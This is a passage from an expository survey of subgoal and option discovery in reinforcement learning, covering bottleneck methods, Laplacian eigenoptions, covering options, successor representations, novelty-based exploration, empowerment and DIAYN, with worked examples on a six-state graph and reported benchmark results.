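The sum is over all start states s and destinations t other than v. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of these that pass through v. The weight w(s, t) reflects how important it is to get from s to t. A state becomes a subgoal if no neighbour has a higher score.

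If all journeys in the six-state example matter equally, we can count each pair of states once. C lies between six pairs, since every shortest path from A or B to D, E or F goes through it. D also lies between six pairs, and every other state scores 0, so C and D are both subgoals.

The weights can reflect the task reward. If A is the only rewarded state and only journeys that end there count, C now scores 3, for the journeys from D, E and F, and D scores 2, for those from E and F. C is still a subgoal, but D is not, because its neighbour C has a higher score. If the only task is to get from B to A, C and D both score 0, the same as every other state, so neither is a subgoal. The same graph can therefore yield two doorway subgoals, one or none, depending on which journeys the designer counts.

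Tic-tac-toe is a less spatial example. Şimşek and Barto gave a weight of 1 to paths that ended in a win for the agent and 0 to all others. The board position with the highest betweenness let the agent create a fork, which is a position with two ways to win on the next turn. Nine other high-scoring positions also let it create a fork.

Another way to account for rewards is through the lengths of the edges. In one grid without walls, moves from dark squares carried a penalty of 0.1 and moves from light squares a penalty of 0.001. Gaps between the dark areas acted as doorways because the paths with the lowest total penalty ran through them. A version of the betweenness method found these gaps, whereas L-Cut and relative novelty found fewer than 0.05 subgoals per trial, scattered at random.

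To test whether the options helped learning, Şimşek and Barto gave agents 100 tasks with randomly chosen goals in each of three environments. One had two rooms, one had a shortcut between distant squares, and the third was a simulated playroom with a light switch, a music button and a toy monkey. Agents with betweenness options learned to reach the goals in far fewer steps than agents with only primitive actions. Randomly chosen subgoals sometimes helped too, but much less.

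### Grouping states at several scales

The methods so far produce a single layer of options, but a large building has corridors and floors as well as doorways. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, group the states into clusters at several scales and make an option for moving between each pair of neighbouring clusters. A good grouping has high modularity, which means that most edges stay within a cluster:

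M = Σ (eᵢ − ρaᵢ²)

The sum is over the clusters, where eᵢ is the fraction of all edges that lie inside cluster i and aᵢ is the fraction with at least one end in it. The designer sets the resolution ρ, and smaller values favour larger clusters.

In the six-state example, three of the seven edges lie inside each room, and four have at least one end there. With ρ = 1, treating each room as a cluster gives 2 × (3/7 − 16/49), or about 0.20. Putting all six states in one cluster gives 0, so the division at the doorway is better.

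Finding the best grouping in a large graph is too slow, so Evans and Şimşek use the Louvain algorithm, a standard approximation:

1. Put each state in a cluster of its own.
2. Move states into neighbouring clusters, one at a time, for as long as this raises the modularity.
3. Treat each cluster as a single node and repeat the process until the modularity stops rising.

Each round produces one level of the hierarchy. An option can start anywhere in its cluster and stops as soon as it enters the next cluster, so its subgoal is a whole region. Options at the lowest level use primitive actions, and those at higher levels call options from the level below. The method doesn't use the task reward to choose the clusters.

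In a grid of rooms, the algorithm produced four levels. The first two divided the rooms into smaller areas, the third had one cluster per room, and the fourth merged two of the rooms. Evans and Şimşek compared agents using these options with agents using several other kinds, including betweenness options, over 40 runs in each of six environments. The agent with their options learned clearly faster in five. The exception was the Towers of Hanoi, where none of the hierarchical agents did much better than one with only primitive actions.

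These comparisons leave out most of the work of discovering options, since the agents began with options trained on the complete state graph. In a smaller test, an agent built the graph as it explored the rooms and revised its clusters five times in the first 5,000 steps. It learned only slightly more slowly than the agent that started with the whole graph, and much faster than one without options. However, this environment was small enough to explore quickly.

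### Environments without bottlenecks

Some environments have no narrow passages. In a ring, for example, every state has the same betweenness, so the score can't be used to choose among them. In such cases, strict thresholds can stop the agent from adding useless options, but then the agent gains nothing from discovery. In the taxi problem, Şimşek and colleagues found that making L-Cut stricter gradually reduced its benefit, although none of the settings they tried did worse than ordinary Q-learning.

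Instead of bottlenecks, *Successor Options* (Ramesh, Tomar and Ravindran, 2019) looks for landmark states inside well-connected regions, because an agent that reaches one can easily get to the rest of the region. Modularity clustering is another alternative, because it can divide a large open room into smaller areas even if there are no walls between them. Bottlenecks can also be poor starting points for exploration, which is one motivation for eigenoptions.

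### Graphs too large to build

Q-Cut's running time grows with the cube of the number of states visited, and computing betweenness takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges. The Louvain algorithm is much faster, with a running time roughly proportional to the number of edges. Evans and Şimşek used it on a simulated office building with about a million states. For a method this fast, collecting enough experience to build the graph is likely to be a bigger obstacle than analysing it.

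L-Cut avoids building the whole graph, so the computation for each cut depends only on the length of the recent trajectory. Relative novelty takes even less computation, a fixed amount per step. Şimşek and Barto also adapted betweenness to work without the whole graph. Their agent took 40,000 random steps, built a new graph from every 1,000 steps, and kept the states that were often local maxima of betweenness. In a six-room grid, these graphs averaged 156 states.

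Short trajectories help only if the agent returns to the same states. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) applied local graph cuts to an environment with one, two or three agents. The method identified the bottleneck clearly with one agent, less clearly with two, and not at all with three. A state records the positions of all the agents, so the number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents, and an episode seldom visits the same state twice. If no state repeats, the trajectory's graph is a chain, which has no well-connected regions for a cut to separate.

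Mesbah, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) argue in *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* that randomness in the environment can also make the graph inaccurate. Their agent keeps two views of a grid, one with individual squares and one that merges them into 3 × 3 blocks, and uses whichever gives the less uncertain policy. The blocks work well in open areas, but near a doorway they merge squares that need different actions, so the agent switches to individual squares. The places where it often switches become subgoals. In a two-room grid, the agent had identified the doorway by episode 40. By episode 50 it had also picked out states along the best route to the goal, so these subgoals depend on the task.

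A continuous environment has infinitely many states, but an agent can still build a graph from a sample. In a game where a ball has to roll past obstacles, Evans and Şimşek sampled 4,000 positions and linked each one to its nearest neighbours. The largest clusters reflected the gaps between the obstacles.

They also suggest letting each node stand for a group of states that are similar under a learned representation. This would make the graph smaller, but the representation would limit which subgoals the agent can find, as a learned goal space does.

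## Finding eigenoptions from the state graph

Options that end in doorways help an agent plan routes between rooms, but an agent searching for a reward it has never seen must also reach the rooms' corners. Eigenoptions take the agent to such distant places. Each one follows a single broad direction through the state graph, such as left to right, and stops when it can go no further. The directions come from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records how the states connect and does not depend on the task reward.

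### What the Laplacian describes

The graph Laplacian is

L = D − A

Here A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of states joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. D is a diagonal matrix containing the number of neighbours of each state. (These are the usual names for the matrices and have nothing to do with the states A and D.) For the six-state example, L is

```
      A    B    C    D    E    F
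A     2   −1   −1    0    0    0
B    −1    2   −1    0    0    0
C    −1   −1    3   −1    0    0
D     0    0   −1    3   −1   −1
E     0    0    0   −1    2   −1
F     0    0    0   −1   −1    2
```

Suppose we give every state s a number e(s), which we can think of as its height. Multiplying L by this list of heights, e, gives the total difference in height between each state and its neighbours. The list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ if this total is λ times the state's height for every state, so that Le = λe.

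If we scale the heights so that their squares add up to 1, the eigenvalue is also

λ = Σ (e(s) − e(s′))²

where the sum is over all the edges. A small eigenvalue therefore means that neighbouring states have similar heights. The smallest is always 0, and in a connected graph its eigenvector gives every state the same height, so it has no uphill direction. The next eigenvector has to include both positive and negative heights while changing as little as possible along the edges. It does this best by changing most where there are few edges to cross.

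In the six-state example, the second eigenvalue is (5 − √17)/2, or about 0.44. Its eigenvector is about 0.46 at A and B, 0.26 at C, −0.26 at D, and −0.46 at E and F. The edge through the doorway contributes 0.27 of the 0.44. In a long corridor with no doorway, the second eigenvector slopes from one end to the other. Eigenvectors with larger eigenvalues rise and fall more often, so they describe finer detail.

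### From an eigenvector to an option

Mahadevan had proposed using these eigenvectors as features for estimating values in 2005. Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, used them to define options:

1. Compute the eigenvectors and take them in order of increasing eigenvalue, leaving out the constant one.
2. For each eigenvector e, set the option reward for moving from s to s′ to e(s′) − e(s).
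3. Make a second option from −e. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so downhill is as good a direction as uphill.
4. Add a terminate action with a value of 0 to the primitive actions, and find the policy that maximises the discounted option reward.
5. Let the option start in any state where some primitive action has a positive value, and stop in any state where none does.

In the six-state example, an agent that starts the first option at F earns 0.20 for moving to D, 0.52 for crossing to C and 0.20 for moving on to A or B. It can earn nothing more from there, so the option stops. The option made from −e runs in the opposite direction and stops at E or F. With both options, the agent earns most of its reward by crossing the doorway but ends deep inside a room.

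The agent receives some reward on almost every move, so these options are easier to learn than one that pays out only on arrival. Every eigenoption also stops somewhere, provided that there are finitely many states and the discount factor γ is below 1. To see why, suppose the agent is at the highest state and keeps moving. Rearranging the discounted sum of its option rewards gives

−e(s₀) + (1 − γ) [ e(s₁) + γe(s₂) + γ²e(s₃) + … ]

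The second term is a weighted average of the heights the agent visits later. It can't exceed the greatest height, e(s₀), so the sum is at most 0 and the agent does at least as well by stopping. An option may also stop at a lower peak, because going downhill gives a negative reward immediately, while discounting shrinks the reward for climbing later.

Eigenvectors further down the list can still produce options that lead to doorways. In the six-state example, three eigenvectors share the eigenvalue 3, and one of them is proportional to (1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1). Flipping its sign gives C and D the highest values, so the option runs to the nearer side of the doorway and stops. But any nonzero linear combination of the three is also an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3, so the options an agent finds here depend on which combinations its software returns.

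### Too few options can slow exploration

Machado and colleagues tested eigenoptions in an open 10 × 10 grid, an I-shaped maze, and a four-rooms grid. In the open grid, which has no bottlenecks, the first options led to the edges and corners. In the four-rooms grid, the first few options led from room to room, and the fifth was the first to stop at the entrance to a doorway.

Machado and colleagues measured exploration by diffusion time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another. Adding the first few eigenoptions made diffusion time longer than with primitive actions alone, but adding many more made it much shorter. They explain that an agent choosing at random keeps picking the long options, each of which can undo dozens of single steps. With only a few options, it therefore spends most of its time on the same few routes.

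The six-state example shows both effects. Its diffusion time is 9.8 steps with primitive actions alone. Adding the first pair of eigenoptions lowers it to 5.8, if we count every step an option takes and let the agent stop as soon as it reaches its destination. But the trip from B to A lengthens from 4.7 steps to 6.5, because one of the three choices at B now leads to the other room. The average improves only because the rooms are so small that the options end at or pass through every state. In a large room, most states lie off the options' paths.

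Options that only lead to doorways did worse. In the four-room environment, an agent with one such option per room had a longer diffusion time than an agent with none, because it kept returning to the doorways and seldom reached the outer corners. In the six-state example, an option that leads to the nearer side of the doorway lowers the diffusion time only slightly, to 9.2 steps.

Randomly chosen subgoals worked less well than those derived from the eigenvectors. Machado and colleagues added options with random end states to the four-rooms grid in 24 different sequences. Most sequences raised the diffusion time by several orders of magnitude until the agent had an option leading to almost every state.

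In another experiment, the agent started in one corner and received a reward of +1 for reaching the opposite corner. It chose at random among primitive actions and eigenoptions while using Q-learning to learn a policy that used only primitive actions, so the options affected the experience it collected but weren't part of the final policy. Using only a few options sometimes slowed learning, and 64 gave the best results. With other starts and goals in the four-room environment, 64 eigenoptions worked better than primitive actions in almost every case. They also worked better than doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but the doorway options were more competitive when the goal was close to one.

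### Trying eigenoptions without the whole graph

The Laplacian of a large environment is too big to write down, so the 2017 paper also gives a version that works from samples. The agent describes each state by a list of features and records how they change, φ(s′) − φ(s), for each new kind of move. It then collects these changes in a table and finds the table's main directions with a standard method called singular value decomposition. If every state has its own feature and the agent has recorded every move once, the method returns exactly the eigenvectors of L.

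Machado and colleagues tried this version on Atari 2600 games, using the 1,024 bits of the console's memory as features and 25,000 recorded changes. In Freeway, where a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a busy road, one option scored 28 points in an episode without using the game's reward. That was close to the scores of the best learning algorithms of the time. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must fetch keys and open doors, some options moved the character toward ladders, ropes and doors.

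The Freeway score is weaker evidence than it may seem. The researchers no longer knew which eigenvectors should come first, so they examined all 1,024 options and picked out interesting ones. The chicken can only move up or down, so an option that reliably moves it up the screen is likely to score well. The agent also chose its actions by looking one step ahead in the game's emulator, which most agents can't do.

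### Covering options

Eigenoptions improve exploration somewhat indirectly, since they began as features for estimating values. In *Discovering Options for Exploration by Minimizing Cover Time*, Jinnai, Park and colleagues (2019) instead choose options to reduce cover time, the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. An agent that hasn't yet found any reward behaves much like a random walk, so a short cover time means it is likely to find the reward sooner, wherever it is.

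Minimising cover time directly is hard, partly because adding an edge to a graph can sometimes increase it. Jinnai and colleagues therefore use an upper bound. For a graph with n states, the expected cover time is at most roughly

n² ln n / λ₂

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a normalised Laplacian. A larger λ₂ means a better-connected graph and a lower bound. The method raises it one link at a time:

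1. Compute the eigenvector that belongs to the second-smallest eigenvalue.
2. Find the states with the highest and lowest values in it.
3. Add two point options, one in each direction between these states.
4. Treat the new link as an edge of the graph and repeat until there are enough options.

In the six-state example, A and B tie for the highest value, and E and F for the lowest. If the method joins A to F, the second eigenvalue of L rises from 0.44 to 1. The new eigenvector is proportional to (1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1), so the method next joins B to E, which raises the eigenvalue to 2. A link between far corners also gave the lowest average distance under Ivanov and colleagues' planning criterion.

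The second link shows how covering options differ from eigenoptions. The first link has changed the graph, so the second targets whatever is now hardest to reach. Eigenoptions all come from the original graph, and their eigenvectors must be orthogonal to each other. Orthogonality is useful for features but has no obvious benefit for exploration. Covering options also take less computation to find, because they need only one eigenvector at a time.

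In a four-rooms grid, eight covering options lowered the expected cover time from 1,094.8 steps to 672.0. Eight eigenoptions, which Jinnai and colleagues converted into point options to simplify the comparison, lowered it to 695.9. Agents with covering options learned at least as fast as agents with eigenoptions in all six test environments, although the results were averages of only five runs. In three of these environments, Jinnai and colleagues also had the agent discover its options while learning the task. In the largest of the three, a maze, this agent reliably found the goal, while an agent with only primitive actions never did.

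### The successor representation

An agent can learn the same directions from the successor representation (Dayan, 1993), without building a graph. Each entry Ψ(s, j) is the expected discounted number of visits to state j when the agent starts in state s and follows a given policy.

For a random walk from A in the six-state example, with γ = 0.9, the entries for A to F are about 2.60, 1.91, 2.46, 1.45, 0.79 and 0.79. Starting from B only swaps the first two numbers, while starting from F reverses the list. Descriptions are therefore similar within a room but not between rooms.

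The agent can learn these numbers in much the same way as it learns values. After each move from s to s′, it updates the entry for every state j:

Ψ(s, j) ← Ψ(s, j) + η [ 1(s = j) + γΨ(s′, j) − Ψ(s, j) ]

Here η is a step size, and 1(s = j) is 1 if the agent was in j and 0 otherwise. Visits to j take the place of the reward.

In 2018, Machado and others showed that the eigenvectors of the successor representation are equivalent to those of the Laplacian, a result that Klissarov and colleagues consider important because the successor representation is so easy to learn step by step. The connection is short to derive. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the policy. If Pe = μe, then

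Ψe = e / (1 − γμ)  and  (I − P)e = (1 − μ)e

where I is the identity matrix. For a random walk, I − P is the Laplacian with each row divided by the state's number of neighbours. The two matrices share their eigenvectors, and the largest eigenvalues of Ψ match the smallest ones of this Laplacian. The 2018 work used the equivalence to find options from the raw pixels of a screen, with a neural network trained on data from a random policy.

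*Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) describes a version of the discovery loop in which the agent derives option rewards from a learned representation. The agent then uses the options to collect experience it was unlikely to get before, and improves the representation with that experience.

Suppose the agent has seen only A, B, C and D, with a single visit to D. The second eigenvector of this smaller graph is proportional to (1, 1, 0, −2), so one of the first options ends at D. E and F are one move from D, so the next representation can include them, and later options can lead further into the right-hand room. An option can therefore take the agent to the boundary of the explored region, even though the calculation uses no information about unexplored states. In four rooms, this approach covered all the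 states more than ten times as fast as a random walk.

### Replacing the matrix with a neural network

Computing all the eigenvectors of a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, as Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*. When the observations are images from a camera or a game, even listing the states is impractical. Newer methods train a neural network to output the eigenvectors' values directly. Based on the definition of the eigenvectors, they train the outputs to change little between successive observations and to be orthogonal to one another.

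Klissarov and Machado (2023), in *Deep Laplacian-based Options for Temporally-Extended Exploration*, built their deep covering eigenoptions on this idea. The option reward is still the change in one output, but each option stops with a probability of 1/10 at each step, whatever the state. An exact eigenoption instead stops when no action has a positive value, which requires very accurate value estimates. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimated task value. When it explores, it sometimes runs a random option instead of taking a single random action.

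The first version of the agent had a separate phase for discovering options. Klissarov and Machado then trained everything at once, starting with random options, and found that this worked about as well. They compared it with several other exploration methods, including one that used a bonus based on exact counts of visits to each state. Their agent matched or beat the others in most tests, including a grid of nine rooms, a larger maze, and tasks with keys and moving obstacles. Its advantage was largest in a task where it had to break through a wall to get a key and then leave by a distant door. The researchers also moved the start and goal of the nine-room grid partway through training, and in one variant closed most of the hallways too. The agent adapted faster than the others in both cases, and its options still led to distant places after the old goal was gone.

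Klissarov and Machado's method was the only one to earn rewards consistently in two three-dimensional navigation tasks. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached a score of 2,500 within a few million steps, but random network distillation, which rewards the agent for seeing things a network predicts poorly, had earlier passed that score within 200 million steps and then continued for two billion. Klissarov and Machado didn't have the resources to run their agent for that long.

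### Adding visit counts

The ordinary Laplacian will keep producing an option that leads to the left-hand room even after the agent has explored all of it and has little left to learn there. In *Novel Exploration via Orthogonality*, Theophilou and Şimşek (2025) add the number of visits to each state to a modified Laplacian. The highest or lowest values of its eigenvectors then fall in the states the agent has visited least, so the options lead from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. They prove that the smoothest eigenvectors have this property if their eigenvalues are real numbers below certain thresholds. Their method, NEO, explored better than eigenoptions and covering options across a large collection of environments, but it needs exact eigenvectors.

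In 2026, Vijayan, Côté-Gauthier and others extended NEO to pixel images. They found that the learned option rewards pointed in the right general direction but were unreliable from one step to the next, so they added a novelty bonus to each one. According to the Montreal AI institute Mila, their best version scored about 1.8 times as much in Montezuma's Revenge as either a direct extension of NEO or the earlier deep Laplacian method. In Venture, another game with rare rewards, it scored 1,135, while the other two scored close to zero. These options depend on both the shape of the environment and the agent's own history, so two agents in the same environment could end up with quite different subgoals.

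### Choosing options by their task value

The agent uses deep covering eigenoptions only for exploration and never learns when an option is worth choosing. Kotamreddy and Machado (2025), in *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, found that estimating the task value of eigenoptions could speed up learning in small environments where the agent stored separate values for each state. They struggled to get the same benefit with neural networks, or when the agent discovered its options during learning.

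Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, made it work with an agent called Wayfarer. It trains three networks at the same time on one stream of experience:

- The representation network learns six approximate eigenvectors, of which the first is constant.
- The skill network learns two options for each of the other five, one for each sign, giving ten in all.
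- The main network learns the task value of every primitive action and every option, and chooses among them.

Because the representation keeps changing, an option that once led to a key may later lead somewhere else. Wayfarer therefore also learns from the single steps inside each option, so it can reproduce a useful route with primitive actions. In one run of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent strongly preferred options soon after finding a new room and relied more on primitive actions as the room became familiar.

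Lintunen and Machado tested Wayfarer on ten Atari games chosen for their difficulty, with the same settings throughout. These are the median scores for six of them:

| Game | Human | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV3 | Wayfarer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 0 | 0 | 2,524 | 5,108 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 100 | 172 | 39,990 | 40,468 |
| Venture | 1,188 | 0 | 692 | 0 | 1,625 |
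| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | −41 | 0 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 16,927 | 17,143 | 18,866 | 33,864 | 5,168 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −14,734 | −16,085 | −29,924 | −29,730 |

Rainbow and IQN are established agents that don't use options. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and trains inside it, and it collects experience from several copies of the game at once. Across the ten games, Wayfarer did better overall than Rainbow and IQN and about as well as DreamerV3. It did best where rewards are rare and far apart. It did poorly in Beam Rider, a shooting game. In Skiing, it scored far below an agent that acts at random (about −17,098).

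Lintunen and Machado also tested the agent without options, because a comparison with other agents can't show that the options were responsible. After half the usual training, the full agent's median score relative to human performance was 2.51 times that of the version without options. The mean was only 1.21 times as high, so the benefit was uneven. Using the options only for exploration worked well in the games that are hardest to explore, but gave worse results overall.

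After 6% of the training, one option in Private Eye, a detective game, could lead the player through streets and secret passages to a gun that takes about 600 correct decisions to reach with primitive actions. In Montezuma's Revenge, two options learned in the first room also used ladders or ropes and avoided skulls in rooms the agent had never entered. The researchers picked these examples by hand, however, so they don't show how the options usually behave.

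The task reward has a limited influence on Wayfarer's subgoals. It affects which options the agent runs, and therefore which experience the representation network learns from, but it isn't part of the option rewards. Other methods include the reward in the representation itself.

### What the eigenvectors leave out

An eigenvector can describe only the part of the environment the agent has sampled. If the agent in the six-state example has never crossed the doorway, its graph is the triangle A, B, C. The two useful eigenvalues are then both 3, so they don't favor any direction. Some early tests of neural-network methods avoided this problem by starting the agent at random places throughout the environment, which gave it the coverage that exploration was supposed to provide. Klissarov and Machado cite evidence that these random starts contributed substantially to the results. Their own agent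 worked without random starts, but the cycle still depends on early options taking the agent at least slightly beyond the states it has already sampled.

The sample also depends on the agent's policy. An agent that has learned to go straight from A to F rarely visits B, so the moves around B have little effect on what it learns. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) describes this dependence as a basic weakness of the successor representation, which goes out of date whenever the policy changes. It proposes building options into the representation to make it more stable. Klissarov and Machado instead let the representation change with the policy. This may fail if the policy changes too fast. Lintunen and Machado describe work from 2025 that proved one such learning method converges if the changes are bounded, and found that it became less accurate when they weren't.

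One-way moves cause a different problem, because the standard calculation needs a symmetric matrix and covering options require that the agent can follow every edge in both directions. Suppose the agent can drop from C to D but can't climb back. If the method treats this edge as an ordinary one, the eigenvector stays the same, and the option that should lead to A or B can still start at E. It stops at D, a doorway the agent can't go back through, because D has the highest eigenvector value it can reach. A covering option from F to A is also impossible. NEO's guarantees extend to graphs with one-way edges, so it is better suited to environments where actions are hard to undo.

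The choice of features matters even when the agent has seen every state. The first eigenvectors of the Laplacian capture whatever changes slowly, which may be something the agent doesn't control. When Lintunen and Machado learned the representation for Freeway directly from the screen, the first useful eigenvector followed the two slowest cars. An option based on it would earn reward as the traffic moved, whatever the agent did. A countdown timer could have the same effect.

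Wayfarer reduces this problem by training part of the representation network to predict the agent's action from the observations before and after it. This makes the network more likely to keep information about things the agent affects. In Freeway, the first useful eigenvector then tracked the chicken's vertical position on the screen. The designers chose this objective because they wanted subgoals the agent could control, so their judgement helped determine where the options led, even without a task reward.

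## Finding subgoals from novelty, control or demonstrations

Bottleneck methods and eigenoptions rely on how states connect, which can be hard to work out from camera images. An agent can instead choose subgoals that are new, that it can reliably achieve, or that a demonstrator seemed to be pursuing. All three approaches can work without a task reward, but they lead the agent to different states.

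### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√N, the formula behind relative novelty, where N is now the total number of times the agent has visited a state. Suppose the agent in the six-state example has visited A 100 times, C 25 times and D once. The bonuses are 0.1, 0.2 and 1, so the agent has a reason to go back through the doorway. After another 99 visits to D, its bonus is also 0.1, and E and F look more attractive.

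In a large environment, almost every state has been visited at most once, so exact visit counts are a poor measure of novelty. Pseudocounts solve this by giving similar states similar counts, and a neural network can estimate the exploration bonus directly from images.

A novelty bonus that fades is a poor subgoal for an option, because the option would lose its purpose once the agent had practised it. The agent therefore needs a lasting record of what was new.

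### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, an algorithm by Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021), keeps an archive of places worth returning to. It groups similar states into cells, for example by shrinking the screen to a few coarse pixels, and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a cell from the archive, favouring those the agent has seldom visited.
2. Return to that cell.
3. Explore from there.
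4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the routes that led to them.

Before exploring, the agent returns to the edge of familiar territory, either by restoring a saved simulator state or by following a goal-conditioned policy. An agent that follows only a novelty bonus may use up the novelty near the start and then have little to guide it back to a distant area it has barely explored.

Any cell in Go-Explore can become a subgoal, so the cells are the agent's goal space. People designed these cells by hand, as Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) point out in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*.

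### Isolating what is new

Bagaria and colleagues object to subgoals that require the agent to recreate a whole state. Suppose we add ten lamps that can each be on or off to the six-state example, which gives 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 states. If the agent reaches D for the first time and makes that exact state a subgoal, it has to return to D with all ten lamps as they were. A subgoal of being at D would instead be met by any of 1,024 states.

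Their agent tries to find the smaller subgoal by itself:

1. It picks an existing option, follows it to its subgoal and explores from there.
2. It checks whether the most novel state it met was more than one standard deviation above the running average.
3. If so, it compares that state with less novel ones from the same stretch of experience and works out which parts of the image account for the difference.
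4. It creates an option that earns a reward of 1 when those parts match again, whatever the rest of the image looks like.

In simple grid environments, the agent carries out the third step by replacing one part of the image at a time with its counterpart from a familiar state. If removing a key from the image makes the novelty score fall sharply, the key becomes part of the subgoal. This can fail when several parts are new only in combination. For Montezuma's Revenge, the agent therefore uses a pretrained vision model to divide the screen into objects and estimates each object's Shapley value, which is the average change in novelty from adding the object, over every order in which the objects could be added.

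One of the resulting subgoals in Montezuma's Revenge was to enter a particular room, regardless of the score or the number of lives left. Another was to be near two skulls while holding a sword. The median subgoal matched about 71 different states, and the number of options levelled off at around 200.

The agent had a better final score than two agents without options in all three test environments. It also beat a version that used the whole image as the subgoal, but that comparison mixes two effects, because an agent that rarely reaches its subgoals also explores less and finds fewer new ones. Bagaria and colleagues therefore gave both versions the same fixed set of novel states from Montezuma's Revenge and turned off further discovery. The version that isolated the novel features scored about 1,100, while the whole-image version stayed at 0.

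This is good evidence that the form of a subgoal matters as well as its location. But the whole-image test was extremely strict, requiring a total squared difference of less than 0.01 across all the pixels, so a looser test might have done better.

The task reward is not used to decide whether a state is novel enough to become a subgoal. But it affects which new states the agent finds, because it influences which options the agent chooses and how it explores after reaching a subgoal. The designers also influence the subgoals through the vision model, which favours distinct objects over less tangible features such as the player's speed.

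### When noise keeps looking new

An agent rewarded for novelty can keep returning to a part of the environment that changes at random, without learning anything useful. Suppose B contains a panel of 20 lights that shows a random pattern at every step. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns. Even after 10,000 visits, there is a 99% chance that the next pattern will be new, so the agent keeps earning the full bonus of 1 at B. D has no lights, so its bonus falls to 0.1 after 100 visits.

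A bonus for events the agent predicts poorly can fail in the same way, because no amount of experience makes random lights predictable. Isolating the novel features doesn't help either, since the lights are what makes each state new. The agent might create an option to reproduce one particular pattern, which it could do only by luck. Bagaria and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their results, where some subgoals depended on moving enemies. They suggest filtering out features the agent can't control.

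An agent can also get stuck without any randomness. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) tested several novelty-seeking methods on the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and none explored the full area the robot could reach. The robot's joints and body can take up so many configurations that an agent can keep finding new ones without travelling far.

### Measuring control

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions affect what happens next. It is the mutual information between the actions and a later state:

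I(a; s′) = H(s′) − H(s′ | a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For n equally likely outcomes, it is log₂ n bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the later state before we know the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once we know it. The usual definition takes the highest value the agent could achieve by varying how often it chooses each action.

In the six-state example, an agent at A can move to two states, so its empowerment over one step is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. At C it can move to three, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The flashing lights don't change these values, because knowing the action doesn't reduce the lights' 20 bits of uncertainty. Those 20 bits therefore appear in both the first and second terms and cancel.

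If the agent picked the states with the highest empowerment as subgoals, it would choose C and D, the states with the most neighbours. Most recent work instead replaces the single action with an entire option and looks for a set of options with distinct, predictable effects.

### Learning options that differ

*Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) introduced DIAYN, the best-known method of this kind. Papers in this area usually call options "skills". Each option has a label z, and a single policy π(a | s, z) carries out all the options. The aim is for each option to be identifiable from the states the agent visits while running it.

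The derivation starts from the mutual information between states and labels:

I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log p(z | s) − log p(z)]

Here p(z) is the probability of choosing option z, and p(z | s) is the probability that option z is running when the agent is in state s. The second probability is hard to compute, so DIAYN trains a neural network, the discriminator, to estimate it. Calling this estimate q(z | s), we have

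I(S; Z) ≥ E[log q(z | s) − log p(z)]

This holds for any q, because the gap between the two sides is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that can't be negative. The agent can therefore raise a lower bound on the mutual information by using the expression in brackets as the option reward:

r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Suppose there are two equally likely options, so p(z) = 1/2. At first, the discriminator gives each option a probability of 1/2, and the reward is log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. Later, option 1 happens to visit C more often, and the discriminator gives it a probability of 0.9 there. Option 1 now receives log₂(0.9/0.5), or about 0.85 bits, for being in C. Option 2 receives log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.32 bits, so it learns to go elsewhere. If the options end up in separate rooms, the discriminator can always identify which one is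 running, and both receive the maximum of 1 bit.

During training, the agent picks a label at random at the start of each episode and keeps it throughout. All labels stay equally likely. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned how often to choose each option, and Eysenbach and colleagues found that it soon chose only a handful. The options it neglected got too little practice to improve. (Option collapse can also occur when options learn from the task reward, but for different reasons.)

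DIAYN also rewards each option for acting as randomly as possible. Random actions near the border between two options' territories may carry the agent across it, so the method favours divisions with short borders. For simple grids, Eysenbach and colleagues proved that dividing the states evenly between two options is close to optimal, and argue that borders at bottlenecks are best. DIAYN can therefore divide an environment at its doorways without building a state graph. Its options learn to occupy the rooms, whereas the bottleneck methods usually create options that stop at the doorway.

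### Which behaviours emerge

In simulated robot tasks, DIAYN's options included running forwards and backwards, hopping, jumping, doing flips and falling over. In some standard tasks, one of the options solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. Starting from the best option sped up later learning, but the comparison didn't count the steps used to discover the options.

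Eysenbach and colleagues then trained a high-level policy to choose among the options. On a task in which the Ant had to visit five points in order, this worked better than three methods without options. It worked better still when the discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass, so that the options had to differ in where they took the robot and not just in its posture. Restricting the discriminator's input in this way amounts to choosing the goal space by hand.

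DIAYN's results depend on the details of the method. In the original experiments, the Ant learned to jump and to walk along many curved paths. Park, Choi and colleagues (2022) report in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* that DIAYN taught the same robot only to adopt different poses on the spot. Their version used continuous labels, while the original used a fixed number of separate ones, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other.

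### Why the options stay local

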